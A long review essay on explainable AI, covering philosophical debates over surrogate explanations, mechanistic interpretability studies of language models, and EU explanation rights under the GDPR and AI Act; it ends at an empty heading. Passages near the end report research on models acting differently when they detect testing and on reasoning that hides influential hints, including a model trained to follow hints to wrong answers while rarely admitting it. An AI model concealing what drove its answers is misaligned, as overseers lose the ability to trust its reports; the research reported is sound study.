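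The comparison between LIME and scientific models is weakest for the features to which LIME gives zero weight. Physicists ignore the attraction between molecules because they have independent evidence that it hardly matters under ordinary conditions. A LIME user's only evidence that a feature hardly matters is the zero itself, and if the zero is wrong, she can't tell from the explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had noticed the resemblance to scientific models in 2019 and, unlike Fleisher, took it as a reason to doubt that most such methods provide understanding.

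### What the model leaves out

Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that a simplified surrogate model can provide some genuine understanding of a network, but they distinguish it from the simple models used in economics. An economist chooses what to leave out of her model, so she has a reasonable idea of when the omission will matter. People who use a surrogate don't know how the network works, so they can't tell what the surrogate leaves out or when that might matter.

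Suppose that the applicant has savings of 2,000 and that the network adds 0.15 to the score of anyone with savings above 10,000. LIME gives her savings a weight of zero because a few hundred more or less wouldn't affect her score. If she inherits 15,000, she could get the loan, but the explanation suggests that the money would make no difference. Fleisher acknowledges that the features LIME treats as unimportant may matter for larger changes. Leaving them out is a reasonable simplification if the bank tells her that it holds only for small changes. An applicant who sees only a bar chart can't look up this limit the way a chemist can look up the conditions under which the gas law works.

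In reply to a similar worry, Fleisher says that scientists can't inspect the evolution of bats or the climate directly either. They judge their models by how well these predict and explain, and he thinks people should judge surrogates the same way. The bank has an advantage over a biologist in that it can run its network on any form it likes, so it could find the jump at 10,000 by trying larger changes. Knoks and Raleigh's point therefore applies to most people who receive an explanation, but it applies less to a developer, who can measure where the surrogate fails, at least for the changes she thinks of trying.

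The comparison with scientific models thus supports surrogates with measured and reported limits. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, makes the related demand that people who use idealisations at least label them. He warns that later work often omits such labels even when the original paper includes them.

Fleisher sets a higher standard for some explanations. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes her the moral reasons for doing so, and he says that these must be true. If the bank cites her low income, that must actually be what drove the decision. He thinks that methods aimed at genuine understanding will ensure this accuracy, but an idealised model could be wrong about what drove the decision. A surrogate may be good enough for a developer looking for faults but not for a letter refusing a loan.

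He also concedes that successful uses may be rare so far, since LIME and SHAP often disagree and some methods are easy to manipulate. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents post-hoc methods from providing real understanding.

### A stricter use of the word

Durán would keep the word "explanation" but use it much more sparingly. According to Knoks and Raleigh, he argued in 2021 that researchers should first decide what counts as a scientific explanation of an AI system and then look for methods that provide one. A scientific explanation increases people's understanding of why something is the case. In his view, "classifications are not explanations", and much of explainable AI offers only classifications and predictions.

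Durán also asks why an explanation drawn from a surrogate should apply to the network. The two would need some formal connection, such as a shared structure, and he complains that nobody specifies it. Knoks and Raleigh add that similarities are easy to find, so somebody has to say which ones count.

He compares typical post-hoc explanations to Ptolemy's model of the planets, in which the Earth stands still at the centre. The model can predict when Mars will seem to move backwards across the sky, but it doesn't explain why.

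Durán's comparison with Ptolemy's model and Fleisher's with the gas law could both be right, but about different surrogates. Mars seems to move backwards because the Earth overtakes it. If the Earth stopped moving, Mars would no longer seem to turn back, but nobody could learn this from Ptolemy's model, where the Earth is already at rest. The gas law is false about molecules but correctly predicts that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. Researchers can therefore check whether a surrogate correctly predicts the effects of changes, as well as the outputs for existing cases. Rudin's imagined surrogate, which had a rule about race although the original model never used race, would fail this check because changing only a defendant's race would alter the surrogate's prediction but not the model's.

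Schuster and Boge (2025), like Durán, hold that trustworthy explanations should reflect the relevant processes behind an algorithm's predictions. John Zerilli asks for less. Herrera, in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the field has sacrificed completeness, and even realism, to make its explanations easy to follow, and that this is broadly the right approach. Zerilli thinks people should expect deeper explanations where the need is urgent and good enough ones elsewhere. Herrera agrees that the field lacks a coherent definition and needs to mature, but he keeps the name "explainable AI".

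### Many questions

Räz defends *pluralism*, the view that there are several notions of interpretability and several notions of explanation. He sorts explanations by what they explain and what they draw on. Some examples are:

| What someone wants to explain | What the explanation draws on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The trained model | A saliency map |
| How outputs depend on inputs | New inputs and the outputs they produce | Testing a model whose workings are secret |
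| How outputs depend on inputs | The model and its training procedure | Research into why networks handle new data well |
| The data, or the world they come from | The model, among other things | Using a network to learn about a disease |

Someone who does not care how a network works can thus still need an explanation that draws on its workings. The applicant wants to know about her score, but the best explanation of it may depend on how the bank trained the network.

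Räz also disagrees with Miller's claim that all explanations are contrastive. If a model is simple enough, a description of the whole model can explain a score without comparing it to anything. A contrast can also leave out something important. The applicant's letter describes what would have to change about her, assuming the same network. She might prefer to ask why the bank used this network when a different model might have given her the loan.

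The purpose of the person receiving an explanation also matters. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a paper that Herrera summarises, gives the example of age. A counterfactual that advises someone how to get a different decision can leave age out, since she can't change it, but one that helps her contest the decision may need to include it. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) similarly sorts explanations by what people want to achieve with them. Some help people form stable generalisations about a model, for example, while others justify its use by describing its role in society.

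Räz holds that an explanation must still be understandable to people and based on facts. These requirements conflict because a complete history of an output, including all the training data and every training step, would be factual but too long for anyone to take in, and shortening it would usually distort it.

Researchers also can't show that a method's explanations are good by matching the method to a philosophical theory of explanation, because philosophers of science don't agree on one. This limits what Erasmus and colleagues could achieve by fitting neural networks to Hempel's theory, even if their argument succeeded. Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. Such a set would answer Páez's objection that stipulating one definition is arbitrary, but Räz admits that nobody has identified it yet.

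Some of the questions that Räz discusses have little to do with users. Many deep networks do well on new cases even though they have so many adjustable parameters, relative to their training data, that one would expect them to memorise the data and do badly. In 2024 Räz found no satisfactory answer to why this happens. Researchers investigating it want an explanation in the ordinary scientific sense, and they would need the word even if heat-map methods were renamed.

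### The model or the world

The last row of Räz's table concerns explanations of the world, while the other rows concern explanations of the model. Knoks and Raleigh warn that philosophers often discuss both kinds in the same paper, and that "model" can mean either the network or a surrogate for it. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, find both kinds in the computer science literature. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Lipton allows that the real goal may be to explore the structure of the data.

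In the loan case, "missed payments lowered her score" describes the network, while "people who have missed payments are more likely to default" describes borrowers. If the bank trained its network on unusual data, the first statement could be true and the second false.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan asks when an opaque network can help people understand the world. In her view the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the network's opacity. She compares networks with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house because of who their neighbours are. The model's value for understanding segregation depends on whether real people move for that reason, and hardly at all on how someone programs it. There is some evidence that people do move for that reason.

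As Knoks and Raleigh describe Sullivan's view, a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin lesions can improve people's understanding of how to classify moles, because doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. Sullivan denies that a network trained to classify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces can provide understanding of how orientation relates to appearance. Without evidence for such a link, even an accurate network could be using something incidental, such as how people pose for photographs.

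Boge and Mosig doubt that a well-supported link is enough. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein shapes, learned from about 170,000 known structures, so much evidence connects it to real proteins. But it does not provide a mechanism that explains why a protein folds into the predicted shape. Räz and Claus Beisbart concluded that scientists need to better understand how such networks work before they can use them to explain phenomena. Boge and Mosig think knowing *what* a network has learned can be enough.

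They give an example from particle physics. Researchers suspected that a network had worked out certain physical quantities on its own. Adding these quantities to a network's training data hardly improved its performance, while removing information about them made its performance collapse. This was good evidence that the network had been using the quantities, although it did not show how the network calculated or stored them.

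### Putting explanations to the test

Páez had called on researchers to "axe the X" in XAI. In slides for a talk, Boge and Mosig instead recommend "taking the X in XAI seriously". They argue that scientists expect an explanation to make predictions that could turn out wrong, so researchers should test anything they call an explanation by checking such predictions.

A test should favour one hypothesis over its rivals. Boge and Mosig use an existing measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains some evidence $E$, which, leaving out background knowledge, is

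$$\mathcal{E}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}$$

The measure runs from −1, when $H$ would perfectly explain the absence of $E$, to 1, when it perfectly explains $E$. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, exactly one of them is true, and $E$ has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The first scores 0.76 and the second −0.66, so observing $E$ would count strongly for the first. The measure can't show by itself that a hypothesis is explanatory, since a falling barometer would get a high score for "explaining" a storm. Boge and Mosig therefore also require that the hypothesis could explain the phenomenon according to at least one existing theory of explanation.

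Their best case comes from pharmacology. Some compounds act on two targets in the body, usually proteins, and drug developers would benefit from knowing which features cause this. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on a particular pair of targets from compounds that act on only one. They used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that most affected the classification. In several of the two-target compounds, these parts together formed caffeine. The forests also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which suggests that the presence of caffeine led them to predict two targets.

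So far this explains only the forests. Feldmann and colleagues then searched the literature to find out whether caffeine also mattered in real compounds. They found a 2008 study of a broad class of caffeine-containing molecules that were not in their sample. These molecules acted on both monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left was a real connection between caffeine and acting on two targets.

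That seems too strong. The single-target compounds with caffeine show that caffeine isn't sufficient, and a literature search doesn't compare the caffeine compounds with similar molecules that lack it. Chemists may also have published more about the caffeine compounds that worked. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule, or comparing a large, varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a group of compounds that don't. Still, the Shapley values gave chemists a hypothesis about molecules, and further evidence could have counted against it.

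A study of tumours illustrates the difference between understanding a model and understanding the world. A network classified images of tissue, and researchers used a stain to check whether the regions it relied on were cancerous. The result was consistent with cancer, but Boge and Mosig acknowledge that it improved people's understanding of the network, not of tumours.

### Evidence for and against

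In 2023 Miller proposed keeping the field of explainable AI but giving it a different task. Decision-support systems usually recommend something and then justify the recommendation. Miller wanted them instead to present the evidence for and against several hypotheses and let people weigh it.

A loan officer might be considering whether an applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. The system would show her the evidence for and against each possibility instead of recommending a refusal. For example, two missed payments might suggest default, but if both fell in the month the applicant changed banks, they might only be the result of a mix-up.

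Two of the experiments with users suggest why Miller's proposal could help. Explanations made people follow the insulin system's advice more often even when it was wrong, and people corrected the apartment model's mistakes better after first making their own estimates. Neither experiment tested the proposal, though, and an officer who must weigh three hypotheses for every applicant may be slower or favour the hypothesis she thought of first.

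The proposal also changes what needs explaining. Usually, the officer wants to know why the network recommended a refusal, and a faithful account of the network would explain that. If the system instead presents missed payments as evidence of default, that is a claim about borrowers. Somebody would have to check it against what borrowers do, because showing that the network relies on missed payments would not be enough to support it.

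## 2023 to 2026: language models and mechanistic interpretability

Most of the methods discussed so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead try to identify the parts of a trained network that produce its outputs and to work out how those parts interact. They compare this to reverse engineering, such as recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

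Much of this research now concerns language models, networks that assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A language model that has read "ABABA" can predict "B". In 2022 Olsson and colleagues attributed this ability to what they called induction heads. Some components find an earlier "A" in the text, and others retrieve the token that followed it. A feature attribution could show that the earlier letters affected the prediction, but not how the model used them.

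Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. The field therefore began partly as a response to the weaknesses of explainable AI. If its researchers could define a mechanism exactly and say how to recognize one, they would have something that explainable AI lacks.

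### One circuit and the whole network

Kästner and Crook describe explainable AI as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a particular user, system and purpose. This works well for narrow questions, such as which change would get an applicant a loan. But the answers remain unconnected, and adding more doesn't reveal how the system works as a whole. People need to know that to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.

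Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a "phone" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but it would not have explained why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to the written words for them, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

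Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks the way biologists study organisms, by dividing a system into functions, locating the parts that perform them and testing the result by experiment. Their example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which Olah and his colleagues generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. Simple edge detectors fed into detectors for lines and slight curves, which fed into the curve detectors.

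The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects instead of curves in general, so the researchers also tried artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. One of the researchers then built a curve detector with the same structure by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

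The curve study is good evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves, but much weaker evidence that researchers can explain a network as a whole, because the circuit covers only one function in the first five layers. Kästner and Crook want *holistic* explanations, which would capture a network's entire functional structure. They distinguish these from global explanations, which may only plot a feature's average effect on the output. By the holistic standard, the curve study is also only part of an explanation, although later work can build on it.

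Critics object that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts don't have to be neurons or layers, since a function may be spread across many neurons. They also think that systems can be divided to varying degrees, and that the only way to find out how far a given network can be divided is to try.

Some of the people making those attempts have since lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. The notes to his July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin suggest that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which would still miss about a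 fifth of them, would help if other safety techniques filled the gaps.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research on whether a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The researchers used *steering*, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken some tendency. This simple technique worked better than more complicated ones. It also doesn't require knowing how the model computes its answers, so researchers can sometimes control a model without being able to explain it.

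### What counts as mechanistic

The word "mechanistic" soon became as unclear as "explainable". Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use, two technical and two cultural. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causes inside the network that explain how it turns input into output. In the broad technical sense, any study of a network's internals counts. One cultural sense covers whatever comes from the community that grew up around Olah's work, much of it concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The other covers all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

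Some researchers propose an even stricter technical sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would fail this test because they don't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. The table compares the five senses on three kinds of research.

| Sense of "mechanistic" | Finding induction heads | Finding that some neurons' activity goes along with a topic | Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs |
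|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal path | No | No | No |
| Narrow technical | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Yes | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is the strangest, because the same experiment can be mechanistic or not depending on its authors. In one case the classification split a single paper. Nanda's 2022 guide counted activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper on editing what models have learned, but classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic. (Two other groups had in fact used the technique in 2020.)

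The original contrast with saliency maps has also faded because some mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this history matters. Researchers who study language had been examining the insides of models for years before the mechanistic community turned to the same models. These earlier researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods and repeating their old arguments.

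So the label still lacks a shared definition. One could be possible if someone is willing to exclude work that currently carries the name.

### Four conditions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a definition under which an explanation of a neural network is mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

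| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network itself, apart from any software around it | Reading a chatbot's written reasoning to learn why it used a search engine |
| Ontic | The things it mentions are real | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps | The metal rod expanded because all metals expand when heated |
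| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | The network responds to whatever matters for its answer |

The pen and rod examples are theirs. For the rod, a causal-mechanistic explanation would be that heat makes its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. The definition does not specify what "falsifiable" means, but the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), calls for clear, testable predictions. It also gives some value to an account of one part of a network if researchers can build it into a complete causal explanation. An account of the curve circuit could therefore have some value even if it does not qualify on a strict reading of "without gaps".

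The ontic condition is more problematic, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define ontic explanations as consisting of real, physical entities but also describe networks as abstract objects, not physical systems. Taken literally, these two statements would rule out every explanation of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to want an explanation to name steps that the network really carries out, which is a sensible requirement and doesn't depend on calling the steps physical.

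They think that such steps are there to be found. In their view, a network that handles new cases well has learned some of the structure of the world, and its internal calculations already form an explanation of its output. They call this the *ur-explanation* and think researchers should try to extract it, whereas a post-hoc method can invent a story that happens to match the outputs. Their standard of success is *explanatory faithfulness*. If an explanation predicts internal activity $\mathbf{s}_i$ at layer $i$, and the network's actual activity there is $\mathbf{x}_i$, then

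$$\mathbf{s}_i \approx \mathbf{x}_i$$

should hold at every layer, for all the inputs that the explanation is meant to cover. *Behavioural faithfulness* is weaker, because it requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, even if they reach them by different routes.

This standard is better than most in explainable AI because it specifies what would make an explanation wrong. But it isn't sufficient, since a complete printout of the network's calculation for one input predicts every layer perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such a printout always exists and call it a formal proof that the input leads to the output. It is essentially the derivation that Erasmus and colleagues offered for the mammogram classifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider the printout a good explanation because it is far too long.

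Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be *compressive*. One equation and a starting position can reproduce thousands of observations of a pendulum, and someone who has the equation understands the pendulum better than someone who has only the observations. A random series of numbers has no pattern, so nobody can shorten it or understand it. But a zip file also compresses data without making it easier to understand, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanations as compressions that help people understand. Their definition again depends on the idea of understanding, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had left undefined in 2017.

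Length alone doesn't solve the problem either. They suggest that the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. The number of parameters divided by its natural logarithm meets this condition. For GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, that gives a length of nearly seven billion, which is too long for anyone to read.

They also accept that no explanation is best for everyone. The best one depends on which concepts a person already has and what she wants to do. Somebody who has to guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than somebody who only wants to adjust it. Miller and Räz found something similar for explanations in general. This view is hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network has a unique ur-explanation, unless only the calculation is unique and the explanations are different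 summaries of it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument that networks contain explanations comes from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, and some philosophers say this would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue similarly that if a network predicts new cases very well, its internal structure probably corresponds to something real. They apply the same reasoning to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's internal activity at each layer, including after researchers have interfered with the network, they conclude that the explanation is probably close to the truth.

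The first step is weak, since Ptolemy's model also predicted the planets well even though it was wrong. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out, a network can do well by memorising answers or combining crude rules of thumb. The second step is stronger because it depends on checking how the network works internally, not just its result.

Even a correct explanation might be beyond people's understanding, because a network could rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant *explanatory optimism*, and they offer no argument that it is true. They start with the explanation and hope that people will be able to understand it, whereas Páez starts with people's understanding and gives up explanations if necessary. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review from within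 the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues likewise find that the methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement.

### From Texas to California

Páez had dismissed talk of causes and mechanisms in networks as an analogy, because a number can't carry a mark. An experiment at the AI company Anthropic gives some reason to doubt this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", which it could have learned as a single association between the two cities. The researchers found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, but they also found patterns of internal activity that represented Texas, and evidence that these led to Austin.

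To test whether the Texas patterns contributed to the answer, the researchers replaced them with California patterns from another prompt. The text still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". If the Texas patterns had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them would not have changed it to California's capital.

The result fits three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activity inside a network *represents* something. The activity must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the thing. The swap meets the last condition because the altered model proceeded as if Dallas were in California.

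The experiment also looks much like marking a causal process, because the researchers changed the activity at one stage and the change travelled through the later layers to the output. Someone who agrees with Buijsman that models are mathematical objects can call this mathematical dependence instead of causation. In either case, the researchers gave a true account of an intermediate step in producing this output, which Páez had said nobody could do for an opaque network. The example therefore contradicts his broader claim, though his objection to the word "cause" may still hold.

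It is less clear how much further the answer extends. Lindsey and colleagues first analysed a surrogate, a more readable substitute for the model, and then tested their hypotheses on the original. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. So there is good reason to believe that networks contain some genuine mechanisms, but it remains open whether mechanisms small enough for people to grasp account for most of what language models do.

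### When the model explains itself

Language models can also explain their outputs in ordinary English. If a chatbot recommended refusing a loan, the applicant could ask why and get a fluent answer that she could understand without charts or technical training. If the only aim is to make AI understandable, such an answer would seem ideal.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case where such an explanation was wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal patterns estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and many texts in the model's training data presumably describe it this way, but the researchers found a different method inside the model.

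This case is harder for Páez than an explanation that merely feels convincing. He judges understanding by whether people draw correct inferences, and a person who applies the school method will correctly predict the model's answer whenever the model adds correctly. By that test she understands the model well. She would fail only if she had to predict the effect of changing the model's internals or find the part responsible for a mistake. Páez does count the ability to repair a system as a sign of understanding, so his account can accommodate the example. But it has to specify which inferences matter, and for an engineer these include some that only a faithful description of the internal steps would support.

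In other cases, the written explanation is misleading about the output itself. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer and an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

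Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

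These figures come from models released in early 2025 and from hints that the researchers planted, so they don't show how often today's models leave out something important in ordinary use. A model that leaves out an influence also hasn't necessarily invented the reason it gives. A hint might lead it to reconsider the question and find a good argument for the suggested answer, and that argument could be part of why it gave the answer.

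The study also does not show that written reasoning has no effect on the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest treating it as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the process without influencing it. This seems too strong, because they also say that a model's performance depends substantially on whether it reasons in writing, and a model that writes before answering uses that text as further input. The term fits an explanation written after the answer much better, because such an explanation can no longer change the answer.

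The results about hints are compatible with the more favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because an explanation can be informative about most cases and still omit the influence that decided a particular case.

Suppose a bank's language model reads a loan application and a note from the branch manager advising against the loan. The model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant has missed two payments and has too much debt. Both statements are true, the applicant understands them, and a bank might properly give such reasons. But if the model would have recommended the loan without the note, she has not learned why it recommended refusal, and clearer writing would not help. The bank could test whether the note changed the recommendation by deleting it and running the model again.

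## 2016 to 2026: the terms used in laws and standards

Researchers who disagree about what "explanation" means can each state their own definition. A bank with a legal duty to explain its decisions has less freedom, because a court can decide what the duty covers. The EU's highest court has done this for credit scores, although the articles it interpreted don't contain the word "explanation".

### A phone contract for ten euros

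The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, and a preamble doesn't create rights by itself. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore did not give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Other scholars disagreed.

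In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough by informing her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

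In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the information the agency had given CK did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, refused to do so, saying that the agency had met its duty, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge to this refusal noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit, whereas according to the assessment behind the phone operator's refusal, she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The agency seemed to have given her a simple account of a different result from the one the operator had used.

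The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value (for example, if every age from 30 to 39 counts the same). The agency would also have to supply the scores that the same rule had produced over twelve months, so that CK could check this information.

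The Court of Justice asked for less mathematical explanations. It began with the word "meaningful", which has different shades of meaning in the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian relevant, and the Spanish and Polish important, while the English and German words can also mean that it must be intelligible. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They also reasoned that the information is meant to help a person contest a decision. She can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it, so they held that the GDPR gives her "a genuine right to an explanation".

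The agency therefore has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The derivation from a network's weights that Erasmus and colleagues count as an explanation would therefore not meet the legal requirement. Companies also can't use the complexity of their system as an excuse for not explaining it. For a score like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

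If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must hand that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

The judgment only partly answers the Vienna court's question of whether CK must be able to check that the agency's account was true. The Vienna court had reasoned that otherwise any company could give people incorrect information. The Court of Justice replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data, but her date of birth can be correct while the account of how the agency used it is false. The judges added that the agency must explain the actual result if it differs from the one it gave her. However, CK had noticed a problem only because the two results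 contradicted each other, and she would have had no reason to suspect a false account that agreed with the refusal.

### Interpreting outputs and explaining decisions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one provision about interpreting and another about explaining. Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called *deployers*, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that are correct and comprehensible to deployers. The high-risk uses in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness, as the security firm usd notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

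The Act doesn't define "interpret", and its meaning affects which models a bank can use. Suppose a loan officer sees an applicant's score of 0.38. If the officer must be able to follow the model itself, as in Rudin's use of "interpretable", the bank can't use a deep network. If the officer only has to know what the number means, the bank could tell her that its cutoff for lending is 0.5 and that, say, 30% of past borrowers with scores near 0.38 defaulted. The second reading fits the wording better, because Article 13 refers to interpreting the output, not the model. But an engineer who had learned the word from Rudin could easily think the EU had banned black boxes from lending.

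Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets affected people demand that the deployer provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

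The GDPR covers decisions made by a computer alone, so Article 86 should matter most when a person decides with a computer's help. It is unclear how many such decisions fall outside the GDPR. The preamble to the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints with *Article 86*, describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. A decision based mainly on an agency's score presumably draws strongly on it, so Article 86 may add little to the GDPR for such scores.

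### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): information about automated decisions | May 2018 | Unchanged |
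| AI Act, Article 13, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanations for people affected | 2 August 2026 | Not among the postponed provisions |

It is unclear whether the right in the last row, Article 86, already applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the general start of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in the chapter it postponed. On paper, people have had the right since August. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. A bank could argue that, legally, no such systems exist until December 2027.

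Article 111 gives the bank a stronger argument. As amended, it exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed chapter starts to apply in December 2027, unless those systems later undergo significant design changes. This exemption covers every credit-scoring system in use today. Read literally, the Act gives the loan applicant no right to an explanation today, and if the bank never significantly changes its network's design, she may never get one under Article 86. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline. A court might read these provisions more generously.

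For now an applicant should rely on the GDPR, but the EU is considering amending that as well. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that legislators were still negotiating those amendments when the Omnibus took effect.

### The refused loan under both laws

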